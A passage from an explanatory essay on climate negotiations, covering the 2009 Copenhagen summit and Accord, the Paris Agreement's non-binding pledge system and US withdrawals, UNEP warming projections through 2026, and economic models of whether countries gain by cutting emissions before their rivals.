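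A mix-up seems more likely than a plot, since anyone trying to exclude China probably wouldn't have put it on the list. But Chinese officials had already seen the Danish draft, and their minister had reportedly waited five hours in the cold to get into the building. The next day, Wen skipped the main leaders' meeting and had He Yafei speak for China, which other governments took as a snub.

### The leaders' meeting

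The best evidence of what happened on Friday afternoon is an accidental recording of about an hour and a half of talks between some two dozen leaders. *How China and India Sabotaged the UN Climate Summit* (Rapp, Schwägerl and Traufetter, 2010), an article in the German magazine Der Spiegel, describes the recording. The draft before the leaders still contained a goal of halving global emissions by 2050. It also had an X and a Y in place of percentages for industrialised and emerging countries.

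Angela Merkel, by then Germany's chancellor, wanted to fill in the numbers. An Indian delegate objected that this would prejudge the options, and she replied that in that case India did not want a legally binding agreement. Norway's prime minister pointed out that India had itself proposed figures for industrialised countries. Then He Yafei said of the 2050 goal, "We cannot accept it." Nicolas Sarkozy, the French president, accused China of hypocrisy for expecting commitments from the West and making none. He Yafei answered that developed countries had produced more than 80% of emissions over 200 years of industrialisation, and that whoever had created the problem was responsible for it.

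According to Lynas, who was in the room for most of the meeting, China also insisted on removing a target that applied only to rich countries, an 80% cut by 2050. He remembers Merkel asking, "Why can't we even mention our own targets?" Her question was fair, because the target would not have required anything of China.

Combined with the global goal, though, the rich countries' target would have limited developing countries' emissions too. Suppose the world emitted 100 units in 1990, of which the rich countries produced 60. Halving the total leaves 50. If the rich countries cut their emissions by 80%, they use 12 of those, and everyone else has 38, slightly less than the 40 they emitted in 1990. By 2009 developing countries were emitting more than twice their 1990 level, so the two targets would have committed them to a cut of more than half, even though the text didn't mention them. Merkel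 made much the same point to the leaders when arguing for the goal. She said that even if developed countries stopped emitting altogether, developing countries would have to reduce their emissions to keep warming to 2°C.

This explains why China refused to have both figures, but not why it still refused the 80% cut for rich countries once the global goal had gone. An EU official told McCarthy and Owen that China expected to be a developed country by 2050 and did not want the figure to apply to it. Or China may have thought 80% was too little, because a rich country that cut its emissions by that much from a high level could still have emitted more than an equal share per person of what the world could safely emit.

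Obama told the leaders it would be hard to move forward without "mutuality", because voters in rich countries had to support both difficult cuts at home and payments abroad. But he then suggested resolving the figures outside the meeting, and reminded Sarkozy that he would not stay until the next day. He Yafei asked for a break to consult. Rasmussen announced that the leaders would meet again in forty minutes, but the meeting never resumed.

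### The deal without Europe

Wen was by then in another room with Manmohan Singh, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jacob Zuma, the leaders of India, Brazil and South Africa. The four countries, which called themselves BASIC, had been coordinating their positions since a meeting in Beijing in November. Shortly before seven, Obama walked in. He was uninvited, according to The New York Review of Books. The five leaders settled the remaining disputes there.

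BASIC got what it wanted on the figures. Ramesh told India's parliament, in a statement published by The Hindu, that the group had also made sure that the Accord was not legally binding and did not mention a new legal instrument. An earlier draft had set a one-year deadline for making the Accord binding, but McCarthy and Owen report that China had the deadline removed at the last minute. In return, Obama got part of what he wanted on verification. Developing countries would verify their own actions and report every two years, with "international consultations and analysis" that respected their sovereignty. Only foreign-funded projects would undergo international verification.

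None of the five countries had a target under the Kyoto Protocol, as World Nuclear News noted in *Copenhagen ends in disappointment* (2009). The Europeans, who had bound themselves first and were offering to do so again, waited elsewhere in the building. This fits the old argument that a country loses bargaining power by committing early, since the EU had already written its 20% cut into law and nobody needed to offer anything in return for it. But the EU could still bargain with its offer of a 30% cut. Another explanation is that the meeting was about Chinese transparency and American money, on which Europe could not speak for the others.

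### "Takes note"

Obama announced the deal and flew home, citing the weather. Many delegates learned of the deal from the internet. At 3 a.m. on Saturday, Rasmussen presented the text to the full conference, proposed giving delegates an hour to read it, and tried to leave the podium while some were still asking to speak. Claudia Salerno of Venezuela banged her country's nameplate on the table until her hand bled.

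Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela said that a small group had no right to write an agreement for everyone else. Tuvalu's delegate also objected to the Accord's content, and compared the offer of money to a bribe for selling his people's future. Di-Aping called the Accord an "incineration pact" for Africa and compared it to the Holocaust, and several delegations asked him to withdraw the comparison. But within his own bloc, the spokespeople for the African Group, the small islands and the least developed countries all wanted to adopt the Accord, weak as it was.

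Most countries in the room supported the Accord, and the American delegate put the number of opponents at "five or six". But a majority could not adopt it, because the parties still had no voting rule. On the first day, Papua New Guinea's delegate had proposed allowing decisions by a two-thirds majority, but the proposal had failed, as similar ones had before Kyoto. At 10:35 that morning, after more than seven hours, the conference agreed to a decision that only "takes note" of the Accord. Countries that supported it could add their names later.

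### The case against China

Ed Miliband, Britain's climate secretary, wrote that China had vetoed both the 50% and the 80% goals against the wishes of most developing countries (quoted in Moseman 2009, *The New Murder-Mystery Game*). He also accused China and a few others of hijacking the talks, according to The Guardian's *Ed Miliband*. Lynas went further, arguing that China had set out to wreck the deal and make sure Obama got the blame.

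The recording confirms that China refused the global goal. The evidence for the rest is weaker than the number of accounts suggests. McCarthy and Owen quote an unnamed witness who says that without China "everyone" would have been "popping champagne corks". Lynas used nearly the same words in his own article two days later, so he may well have been the witness. His claims about what China intended are guesses, and Lee and Johnston point out that he was not in the room when Obama and the BASIC leaders made the final deal.

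Other developing countries acted with China. Ramesh told parliament that the Accord contained no figure for 2050 because developing countries, "particularly India", had insisted on leaving it out. He argued that such a goal would become a binding commitment for countries that had none under the Climate Convention. He presented the omission as a success. According to McMahon's *Why the ‘political agreement’ in Copenhagen was not a failure*, he told journalists afterwards, "I did not go to Copenhagen to save the world". He said his job was to protect India's right to economic growth.

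Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Jiang Yu dismissed Miliband's accusations as baseless and politically motivated. She said they were an attempt to "shirk the obligations of developed countries" and to divide developing countries, according to The Irish Times' *China rejects British talks claims*. Her reply does not answer the charge that China removed the numbers. He Yafei made a better defence in the meeting when he argued about who had caused the problem.

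### Defending the Kyoto split

Prospect's *Final Copenhagen wrap-up* (2009) explained China's conduct more sympathetically, as fear of any agreement that might replace Kyoto rather than an intent to wreck the talks. Kyoto spared developing countries from limits and also brought them money. By Prospect's figure, India alone had received $6.5 billion in investment since 2005. Lee and Johnston argue, similarly, that China and India removed numbers from the Accord so that nobody could present it as Kyoto's successor.

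Developing countries had good reason to suspect that rich countries wanted to replace the Kyoto Protocol. Japan and Australia wanted one treaty for everyone, and the EU had said that Copenhagen should produce something more inclusive than Kyoto. The rich countries had a good argument, since extending Kyoto would have left out the two largest emitters. But a developing country that gave up the protocol would have traded other countries' binding commitments for a new negotiation over its own commitments.

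But fear of losing Kyoto cannot be the whole explanation. In the first week, Tuvalu called for two binding treaties, an extended Kyoto Protocol and a new one beside it. Dozens of small island states and other vulnerable countries supported a formal discussion of new protocols, but China, India and Saudi Arabia opposed it. Tuvalu's plan would have kept the rich countries' obligations, so the main thing left to object to was a second treaty that might bind China and India.

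### A president who could not bind his country

In June 2009 the US House of Representatives had passed a bill to limit emissions, but the Senate had put it aside to work on healthcare. The bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, and a treaty would have needed 67. Senators were asking about China, as they had in 1997. Lynas thought that Obama needed above all to show he could "deliver China", so that opponents could not say American limits would help Chinese industry.

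The lack of a mandate from Congress seems to have given other large emitters less reason to make commitments of their own, as *After Copenhagen*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, concludes (Dadush, Eidelman and Smith, 2009). Obama was also asking for less than the Europeans were. IISD names the United States as the most prominent supporter of letting countries submit their own pledges, and Dialogue Earth's *Recording reveals dramatic Copenhagen closing* interprets the recording as showing that Obama took advantage of China's and India's refusal to move towards the non-binding approach he already preferred.

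Either refusal would have been enough to prevent a treaty covering the largest emitters. If China had offered a binding limit, Obama could have taken it to the Senate, but he could not have promised how the Senate, which never passed the climate bill, would vote. And a binding American cut might not have changed China's mind, because Wen and Ramesh said that developing countries should not have binding limits, and did not say that they were waiting for the United States to go first.

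### What the Danes could have changed

The complaints about the hosts are mostly justified. The venue held 15,000 people, and more than 40,000 wanted to enter. Prospect reports that the Danes kept China's lead negotiator out for three days. Rasmussen had little experience of international politics, and South Africa's environment minister blamed the Danes for creating distrust. Ramesh said Hedegaard admitted to him that the leak of the Danish draft was a "death blow" to the summit (BusinessGreen, *Copenhagen destroyed by Danish draft leak, says India's environment minister*).

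Bad management largely explains why the conference only "took note" of the Accord, but it doesn't explain why there was no treaty to adopt. A better chair might well have persuaded the last five or six countries to let the conference adopt the Accord. The leaders might also have had a usable text on Thursday morning and an extra day to argue over it, and perhaps one or two of the numbers would have stayed in it. But none of this would have given Obama the 67 Senate votes a treaty needed or made China and India want binding limits.

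### Did the conditional offers draw anyone upward?

The EU, Japan and Australia had all promised to do more if others did. If these promises worked as intended, at least one country should have raised its own offer in response.

The closest thing to evidence that Europe's conditional offer influenced other governments comes from before the summit. The United States announced its target on 25 November, China followed the next day, and India a week later. That timing suggests that the three governments were watching one another and that none wanted to arrive with nothing, but there is no sign that they were trying to earn Europe's extra ten points.

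Wen told the summit that China had attached no condition to its target, had not linked it to any other country's, and would meet it whatever the conference decided. Yang added that the target was "non-negotiable". This was generous in one way, because China was not using other countries' inaction as an excuse, but it also meant that no offer from Europe could make China raise its target. Wen may have said this partly for effect, but China did not change its figure in Copenhagen, and neither did India or the United States.

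The offers gave other governments little reason to accept limits. Going from 20% to 30% would have cut the EU's emissions by roughly another half a billion tonnes a year, about as much as China's were growing every year, which made it a poor exchange for a limit on that growth. The conditions were also vague. The EU asked for "comparable" efforts without fixing in advance what would count, so another government could not be sure that a bigger cut would trigger the higher offer. Afterwards the EU stayed at 20% and Australia at 5%, and Japan eventually abandoned its 25%. These particular offers failed, but their failure is weaker evidence about how binding offers with precise terms would have fared, since nobody made any.

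### What the Accord contained

The *Copenhagen Accord* (UNFCCC, 2009) recognises the scientific view that warming should stay below 2°C. It sets no global target for 2050 and no year by which emissions should peak. It says only that they should peak "as soon as possible", and later in developing countries. It ends with two blank tables. Annex I countries had until 31 January 2010 to enter their 2020 emission targets in one, and developing countries had until the same date to enter their planned actions in the other.

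Developed countries also promised developing countries nearly $30 billion for 2010 to 2012 and set a goal of raising $100 billion a year for them by 2020, some of it to go through a new Green Climate Fund. Clinton's condition remained in softer language, with the larger sum to come "in the context of meaningful mitigation actions and transparency on implementation". A review in 2015 would consider whether to aim for the 1.5°C limit that the small islands had asked for.

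The Accord was weaker than Kyoto for the rich countries, whose new targets would have no legal force, but its coverage was broader. C2ES's *Outcomes of the U.N. Climate Change Conference in Copenhagen*, a summary from an American climate think tank, notes that every major economy, including China, made an explicit pledge for the first time. About 140 countries expressed support for the Accord within a year.

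Few people saw this as a model at the time. The BASIC ministers met in January 2010 and agreed that the Accord was useful only as an input to the two official tracks, according to Inter Press Service. Mexico's environment minister, whose country would host the next summit, told Rapp and colleagues that simply going ahead with the Copenhagen paper "would be a disaster". Dadush and colleagues were among the exceptions, arguing three days after the Accord that the insistence on binding targets had been a mistake, and that countries might have promised more if everyone had known from the start that the pledges would not be binding.

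By the time Dannecker and colleagues interviewed participants, many had come to hold a similar view. One observer who had thought of Copenhagen as a catastrophe now called that "a lazy and wrong interpretation". Like the Accord, the 2015 Paris Agreement let each country choose its own figure and put rich and developing countries under one agreement. It also kept the 2°C limit and the $100 billion. These similarities do not prove that the Accord caused the later agreement. The United States had wanted a system of national pledges before Copenhagen, and China and India had already ruled out the main alternative, so governments might have ended up with something like Paris even if Copenhagen had produced no document.

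## How did the Paris Agreement avoid the question of who binds first?

The Paris Agreement of December 2015 set no binding emission targets, so no country had to accept one before its rivals did. Each government picks its own target and breaks no law by missing it, but it must submit a new pledge every five years and report on its emissions. China, India and the United States all accepted these terms, although Kyoto had never bound any of them to a limit. The United States has since left twice. Projected warming has fallen a good deal since 2015, though it is still well above the limit that governments set in Paris. Cheap solar panels may have done more to lower the projection than the pledges did.

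### "Applicable to all Parties"

The year after Copenhagen, governments meeting in Cancún wrote the main parts of the Accord, including the pledges, into official decisions that were not legally binding. They did not settle what would follow Kyoto's first targets, and that question came up at the next conference, in Durban, South Africa, in December 2011.

According to C2ES's *Outcomes of the U.N. Climate Change Conference in Durban, South Africa* (2011), developing countries insisted on a second round of Kyoto targets. The EU would accept one only if governments also opened talks on a binding agreement covering all the major economies. The United States, Japan, Australia, Canada and Russia said any such agreement must include commitments from the major developing countries, and for the first time China and India appeared to agree.

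The EU's offer was conditional, like its offer of a 30% cut in Copenhagen, but this time it worked. The condition was clear and easy for other governments to meet, since opening talks on a binding agreement did not oblige anyone to sign one. In return for the talks, Europe and a few others also agreed to take on new Kyoto targets, which developing countries badly wanted.

Negotiators argued most over one sentence about what the talks should produce. The draft before the closing session called for "a protocol, another legal instrument or a legal outcome" (UNFCCC, 2011). The EU objected that a non-binding conference decision might count as a "legal outcome". At 3 a.m., more than a day after the conference should have ended, negotiators huddled in the hall and changed the last option to "an agreed outcome with legal force". Bodansky (2016), a law professor, explains in *The Legal Character of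 the Paris Agreement* that this phrase had no accepted meaning. The EU could take it to mean a treaty, while India could argue that a conference decision would be enough if it recorded actions that had legal force within each country.

The new agreement would also be "applicable to all Parties", unlike the limits the Berlin Mandate had called for. The Durban sentence did not mention common but differentiated responsibilities, and diplomatic sources told Third World Network's *TWN Durban Update No. 25* (2011) that the United States had been especially firm about keeping such principles out. But an agreement that applies to everyone can still set different obligations for different countries. The principles returned in 2013, when the parties to the UNFCCC decided in Warsaw that the Convention's principles would guide the talks.

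In Warsaw, governments also had to decide what to call countries' promises. Many thought "commitments" sounded binding, so they chose "contributions" instead. Werksman (2020), a lead negotiator for the EU, says they picked the word because it was "devoid of meaning". In *Remarks on the International Legal Character of the Paris Agreement*, he argues that this choice made binding targets less likely but a binding treaty more likely. Governments that did not have to fear being held to a target could be more relaxed about the treaty's legal form.

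In November 2014, President Obama and China's president, Xi Jinping, announced their targets together in Beijing. The United States would cut its emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025, and China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. Neither country had to go first, and other governments could no longer justify withholding their own targets by pointing out that the two largest emitters had not announced any. By the end of the Paris conference, more than 180 countries had sent in pledges, so delegates did not have to bargain over national figures as they had in Kyoto.

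### What a country must do

The pledge is called a nationally determined contribution. Bodansky examines the agreement's verbs to determine which duties are binding. "Shall" generally creates a legal obligation, "should" makes a recommendation, and "will" expresses an expectation.

| | What the agreement provides | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Making a pledge | Each country prepares one and submits it, with the information needed to understand it | Yes |
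| The size of the pledge | Each country decides | No |
| Acting on the pledge | Countries pursue measures at home "with the aim of achieving" its objectives | They must pursue measures, but need not carry out the pledge itself |
| Meeting the pledge | No duty | No |
| Reporting | Each country regularly reports its emissions and its progress | Yes |
| Renewing the pledge | A new one every five years | Yes |
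| Promising more each time | Each new pledge "will" go beyond the last | Probably only an expectation |

The EU knew it could not get a duty to "achieve" the pledges, because the United States, China and India had all rejected targets of that kind, so it proposed a duty to "implement" them. A country would have had to carry out its plan but not guarantee the result. The United States thought this was too close to a duty to "achieve" the pledges and refused it, but joined the EU in pressing for strict rules on reporting and renewal.

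The United States pledged to cut its emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025, but that year they were only about a fifth below it. The country was still a party to the Paris Agreement in 2025. Missing the target did not breach the agreement, though failing to submit a pledge would have.

Technical experts review each country's reports, and other governments can then ask questions about them. A committee can look into failures to comply, but it cannot punish anyone. Every five years, starting in 2023, governments also assess their collective progress, which is meant to inform the next round of pledges. No one can order a country to promise more. The EU and the United States both expected the reviews to partly substitute for legal force by making it more likely that others would notice and criticise a country that did badly.

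These rules also partly settled the quarrel over who would check China's figures. After Cancún, developed and developing countries had separate review procedures. The Paris Agreement put both groups under one system, with leeway for countries that lack the capacity to meet all its requirements. China had resisted outside checks in Copenhagen, but it now accepted them on a target it had chosen and could legally miss.

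### The last-minute change to Article 4.4

Obama could not expect the Senate to approve a climate treaty. Eighteen years after the Byrd-Hagel vote, Republicans held 54 of the 100 seats, so a treaty would have needed 21 Republican votes to reach the required 67, even if every other senator had voted yes. Other governments understood this. In testimony to the House Science Committee, a critic of the agreement quoted the French foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, as saying that "if it comes to the Congress, they will refuse."

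American presidents can join some international agreements on their own authority. As Bodansky explains, the Obama administration wanted every binding duty in the Paris Agreement to be one that the president could accept without a vote. A duty could qualify if it was procedural, if the Senate had already approved it as part of the Climate Convention in 1992, or if it matched existing American law. A binding emission target would not have qualified. In October 2015 the State Department told the chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that it was not seeking one.

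On 12 December, the last day of the conference, Fabius, who was presiding, released what he presented as the final draft. Article 4.4 said that developed countries "shall continue taking the lead by undertaking economy-wide absolute emission reduction targets", where every earlier version had used "should". Lederman (2015), a law professor, describes what followed in *The constitutionally critical, last-minute correction to the Paris climate change accord*. John Kerry, the US secretary of state, who had spoken in the Byrd-Hagel debate as a senator, told the French, "We cannot do this and we will not do this." The French reportedly warned that reopening the text could bring down the deal, because India and others also wanted late changes.

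The draft would have legally required developed countries to have an economy-wide target, while developing countries were only "encouraged" to move towards one. Each country would still have chosen the size of its target, so the United States would not have had to meet any particular figure. But treating the two groups differently would have brought back a small part of the Kyoto split, and Werksman notes that the Americans objected to this difference as well as to the legal form.

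The French took responsibility for what they called a clerical error. The Convention's secretariat put "should" back along with some minor corrections, and the conference adopted the agreement by acclamation. Reports attributed the mistake to tired staff. An accident seems plausible, since anyone who wanted the Americans in the agreement had good reason to avoid "shall".

Obama accepted the agreement in August 2016 without asking the Senate. It is a treaty under international law, but American law reserves that word for agreements the Senate has approved, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Climate Change* (2016). Critics in Congress argued that the agreement should have gone to a vote. Some members introduced resolutions to oppose it or set conditions on joining, but none advanced, according to the same report.

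The United States and China formally joined on the same day, 3 September 2016. The entry-into-force threshold was again 55 parties and 55% of emissions, but the 55% was now a share of the whole world's emissions instead of only Annex I's. By the official figures, China produced 20% and the United States 18%, so the agreement could in principle have taken effect without either, and no single country could hold it up as Russia had held up Kyoto. It entered into force on 4 November 2016, less than eleven months after its adoption, whereas Kyoto had taken more than seven years.

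### China's status

The Paris Agreement refers to "developed" and "developing" countries without defining them, and it does not use the 1992 lists to assign duties to cut emissions. Every country must make a pledge. The remaining difference is in Article 4.4, where developed countries "should" have absolute targets for their whole economies and developing countries are encouraged to adopt them over time. Werksman thinks the agreement has left the old definitions behind, but adds that other governments still expect the countries classed as developed in 1992 to take the lead.

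The split lasted longer in the rules on money. Developed countries must provide finance, as they already had to under the Convention, while others are only encouraged to. China therefore has no obligation to pay. At the 2024 conference in Baku, rich countries wanted it to share responsibility for a new goal of $300 billion a year by 2035. The final text gave developed countries the lead and invited developing ones to contribute voluntarily. China would not accept a duty to contribute, though it told the conference that it had provided or raised 177 billion yuan (about $24 billion) for other developing countries since 2016.

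American politicians of both parties object to China's status as a developing country. In March 2023 the House of Representatives voted 415 to 0 for a bill that directed the State Department to oppose that status in international organisations. They have a reasonable case, since China is the world's largest emitter and its emissions per person are now higher than Europe's, though still lower than America's. China replies that its income per person is far below that of rich countries and that its emissions have built up over a much shorter time.

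Reclassifying China would change less than this argument implies. China might have to pay, but it would not be bound to any emissions figure, because developed countries aren't bound to one either. On emissions, China would at most go from being encouraged to adopt an absolute target to being advised to have one.

Even so, Xi told a UN summit by video in September 2025 that China would cut its net greenhouse gas emissions to 7–10% below their peak by 2035. China's earlier headline targets had all let emissions grow, at least for a time. The new target covers every greenhouse gas and the whole economy, but it does not set a level for the peak, so a higher peak would allow higher emissions in 2035. If emissions peaked in 2025, they would have to fall by about 0.7% to 1% a year to meet the target.

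### Pledges that depend on money

Many developing countries have made two pledges, an unconditional one that they mean to meet on their own and a larger one that depends on help from abroad. In 2022, for example, Indonesia promised to bring its 2030 emissions 31.89% below what it would otherwise emit, or 43.2% below with international support. It forecast emissions of about 2.87 billion tonnes without new policies, so the unconditional pledge would bring them down to about 1.95 billion tonnes and the conditional one to 1.63 billion. Indonesia wants international help to pay for the additional cut of roughly 320 million tonnes. If the forecast was too high, both pledges are easier to meet than they look.

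Most such conditions concern finance, technology or training rather than other countries' cuts. The EU and Australia had gone to Copenhagen with offers to cut more if others did too. These offers had largely disappeared by Paris, where the EU promised to cut emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 whatever others did. Conditional contributions are less like the Copenhagen offers than like the Convention's provision that developing countries' efforts would depend on money from developed ones.

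Payments can still help in the free-rider pattern. In the earlier example, B would not make a cut that cost it 6 and brought it only 4, even though the cut would also bring A 4. If A paid 3 of the 6, each country would gain 1, and neither would have to promise anything about its own emissions. B would have to trust A to pay, though, and rich countries reached their Copenhagen goal of $100 billion a year only in 2022, two years late. Many conditional pledges do not name a payer, so no particular government is at fault when the money does not come.

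The conditional parts of the pledges also make only a small difference. *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025), a summary from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), projected warming this century of 2.5°C if countries met only their unconditional pledges and 2.3°C if they also met the conditional ones. Meeting the conditional pledges would therefore reduce warming by about 0.2°C, and UNEP expected the American withdrawal to cancel about half of that.

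### The American exits

Obama had joined the agreement without the Senate, so his successor did not need the Senate to leave it. In June 2017 President Trump announced that the United States would withdraw, complaining that the agreement let China increase its emissions for another 13 years. China's pledge did allow that, but the agreement did not stop the United States from increasing its emissions either, so Trump was treating the American pledge as though it were binding.

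No party could give notice of withdrawal in the agreement's first three years, and withdrawal took another year after that. The American exit therefore took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after the election in which Joe Biden defeated Trump. The United States rejoined under Biden in February 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on the day he returned to office in January 2025. The three-year wait no longer applied, and the withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026. The United States is now outside the agreement along with Iran, Libya and Yemen, which never ratified it.

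In January 2026 Trump also ordered the United States to withdraw from the Climate Convention itself, which takes effect a year after formal notice. This withdrawal may be harder to reverse than leaving the Paris Agreement. Only parties to the Convention can join the Agreement, and American lawyers disagree about whether a later president could rejoin the Convention based on the Senate's 1992 vote or would need a new one.

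No other country followed when the United States first left the Paris Agreement. After Trump returned to office, Argentina's government talked of leaving, but the American departure is the only one that appears in accounts of UNEP's 2026 projections. More countries pulled back from Kyoto. Canada withdrew from the protocol, and Japan and Russia then took no targets in its second round. This comparison makes the Paris Agreement look somewhat stronger than it is, because a government that dislikes its own Paris pledge can simply miss it and has little to gain from leaving.

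Leaving the Paris Agreement does not in itself raise emissions. Trump has also reversed American climate policies, which he could have done without leaving. But the withdrawal does remove the American pledge from the world's total. In December 2024, Biden had promised to cut emissions by 61–66% from 2005 levels by 2035, and Trump disowned that pledge about a month later.

### Where the pledges lead

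Each year, UNEP estimates how much the world would warm by 2100 if governments kept only their current policies, and how much if they also met their pledges. The latest estimates came out on 21 October 2026.

| Projected warming by 2100 | Around 2015 | 2024 report | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policies | A little under 4°C | 3.1°C | 2.8°C | 2.8°C |
| Pledges met in full | 3–3.5°C | 2.6–2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.6°C |

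Small changes in projected warming from year to year mean little. Updated methods accounted for 0.1°C of the improvement between 2024 and 2025, according to *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025) by PBL, a Dutch research institute that worked on the UNEP report. Most of that year's progress on pledges then disappeared. Renewable Matter's *Emissions Gap Report 2026* (2026) attributes the worse outlook to the American withdrawal and revised estimates of past emissions, and reports that new pledges made a negligible difference. If countries also met their longer-term promises to reach net zero, warming would be 2.1°C.

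Projected warming under current policies has dropped by about 1°C since 2015, which is too much to attribute to changes in method. Yet emissions have not clearly begun to fall. They were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, about the same as in 2024, though Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) notes that their average growth slowed from 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% since 2016. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 increased theirs by 7.2 billion, according to UNEP's summary, reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

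In Paris, governments agreed to hold warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. UNEP now considers it impossible to avoid passing 1.5°C. In its most ambitious remaining scenario, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100, which requires emissions to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035. Current pledges would cut them by 11–15%. Even UNEP's scenario for staying below 2°C requires a cut of 24%.

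In the 2026 report, the 2035 gap between the pledges, including the conditional ones, and the 1.5°C scenario is 16 billion tonnes. Measured against the previous year's scenario, it would have been 25 billion. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who worked on the report, warns that the smaller gap is not a sign of progress, because it shrank only when UNEP replaced a scenario that was no longer possible with one that allows more warming.

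### Did the pledges change what countries did?

Non-binding pledges brought more countries in. Kyoto's second round of targets covered about 15% of the world's emissions, while nearly every country made a pledge for Paris. Bodansky reports the American argument that if countries had been obliged to carry out their pledges, fewer might have taken part, or they might have promised less for fear of falling short. He thinks making the Copenhagen pledges binding would probably have had the same effect. He also cautions that research has not settled whether binding agreements work better than non-binding ones, which is hard to test because nobody can rerun the talks with only the legal form changed.

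It is much more doubtful that countries then cut their emissions because of their pledges. India promised in 2015 that 40% of its power capacity would come from sources other than fossil fuels by 2030, and it met that target in 2021. It raised the target to 50% and met it in 2025, five years early. Rogelj observes that countries on track to meet their pledges have typically set targets much weaker than current trends would deliver. China's 2035 target may be another example, since many analysts expected the country to do better.

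That cannot be true of every country, because many others still need stronger policies to meet their pledges. This gap does not show that the pledges are changing what those governments do. Taken together, the pledges would not achieve much more than existing policies. UNEP's two projections for 2026 differ by only 0.2°C.

Solar and wind power probably deserve much of the credit for the lower projections. Renewable Matter reports that renewable power capacity has grown three times as fast as forecasters expected when governments adopted the Paris Agreement, and solar seven times as fast. Germany's subsidies and China's factories had begun to push down the price of solar panels well before 2015. UNEP also finds evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions. The agreement probably led some governments to adopt such policies, either by giving them a pledge to meet or by strengthening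 the policies' supporters at home, but this effect is very hard to measure.

The five-year renewals offer a better test, because governments have to submit new pledges and are expected to promise more each time. Pledges for 2035 were due in February 2025. By that September only 64 parties had submitted or announced one, according to Carbon Brief's coverage of the 2025 UNEP report, and only 13 countries, with less than 1% of global emissions, had strengthened their targets for 2030. By October 2026 about a third of all countries had still not submitted a new pledge and faced no penalty, although submitting one is among the few things the agreement legally requires.

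## Was waiting for rivals what held climate policy back?

From Kyoto to Copenhagen, governments that refused limits kept pointing to others that had none. Most economists took this argument seriously, because a country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost and shares the benefit with everyone else. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) quotes a typical statement by the economists Barrett and Stavins: "as others mitigate more, a country's incentive to mitigate at the margin falls." On this view, a climate treaty is mainly a way to stop countries from free-riding on one another.

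Some political scientists think negotiators spent twenty years on the wrong problem. They argue that the important fight was inside each country, between people who would gain from climate policy and people who would lose. The record partly supports them. Waiting for rivals explains much of how rich countries bargained with one another, but it was only one of two obstacles in the US Senate, and it describes China's and India's position poorly.

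### How going first can backfire

In 1991, the Norwegian economist Michael Hoel published a well-known warning against unilateral cuts, which a country makes without waiting for others. Brandt (2003) sets out the model behind it in *Unilateral actions*. In this model, each country benefits from the total cut but pays only for its own, and each extra unit cut is worth a little less than the one before.

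Suppose the first unit that either country cuts is worth about 30 to A and 30 to B, and every further unit is worth 1 less. A country's own first unit costs it almost nothing, and every further one costs 1 more. Each country keeps cutting until its next unit would cost more than that unit is worth to the country itself.

| | A cuts | B cuts | Total cut | A's net gain | B's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
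| Neither moves first | 10 | 10 | 20 | 350 | 350 |
| A binds itself to cut 14 | 14 | 8 | 22 | 320 | 386 |
| Both agree to cut 12 | 12 | 12 | 24 | 360 | 360 |

When A binds itself to cut 14 units instead of 10, further cuts are worth less to B, so B cuts 8 instead of 10. A's extra 4 units of cuts therefore lower total emissions by only 2. A is worse off by 30 and B is better off by 36.

A has also lost bargaining power. Before it moved, both countries would have gained by agreeing to cut 12 each. Now B would get only 360 from that agreement and gets 386 without one, so it refuses. If the two would otherwise have made the deal, A's moving first has reduced the total cut from 24 to 22. They could still negotiate a different deal, but B would cut less and A more than in the original. If A's cuts are more expensive than B's, that deal can also produce a smaller total cut than the original. Hoel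 concluded that a unilateral cut lowers total emissions by less than the cut itself, and can even raise them.

This problem is worse when countries do not know each other's costs. Konrad and Thum (2014), in *Climate Policy Negotiations with Incomplete Information*, found that in such bargaining an early commitment to large cuts leaves less to gain from a deal, and so makes a deal less likely.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose A offers to pay B for a cut that is worth 20 to A. B knows what the cut would cost, but A knows only that the cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20. A high offer leaves A with little, and B will probably reject a low one. A's best offer on average is 10, which B accepts half the time. Now suppose A has already cut so much that B's cut is worth only 16 to it. A's best offer falls to 8, and B accepts only 40% of the time. Deals that would have benefited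 both countries fail more often, even though both have acted reasonably.

This depends on how much a cut in one country lowers the value of cuts elsewhere, which for climate change seems to be very little. Bréchet, Eyckmans and colleagues (2010), in *The impact of the unilateral EU commitment*, used an economic model of six world regions to test the EU's promise to cut emissions to 20% below their 1990 level. The promise required the EU to emit 24% less in 2020 than it would have under a continued Kyoto agreement. In the model, the United States responded by raising its emissions by 0.18% and China by 0.34%.

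In the example, B cancelled half of A's extra cut, but in this model the countries outside the agreement cancelled almost none of it. Warming depends on gas that has built up over many decades, so one region's cut hardly changes how much the others gain from cutting another tonne. The figures cover only other governments' climate policies, not leakage through trade or fuel prices. But even with trade, Copeland and Taylor (2005) find in *Free trade and global warming* that cuts by one group of countries can sometimes lead others to cut as well. Alongside free-riding and leakage, they include an income effect, because people tend to want stricter environmental policy as they get richer.

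Hoel's warning about emissions therefore looks weaker than his warning about bargaining. Bréchet and colleagues found that the EU's promise left outsiders that did nothing slightly better off, the United States by 0.3% and China by 0.6%. That gave them a little less reason to join later.

### What others can learn from a first move

Hoel assumed that everyone already knows what cuts cost. Brandt drops that assumption and gets different results depending on whether countries' costs are alike.

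If governments don't know each other's costs of cutting emissions, a government gains by seeming to have high costs, because the others then expect less from it and cut more themselves. Announcing high costs will not convince anyone, since a government with low costs would announce the same thing. A government whose costs really are high may need to prove it by cutting even less than it otherwise would. Some refusals in the climate talks may have been signals of this kind, though they would be hard to tell from honest ones.

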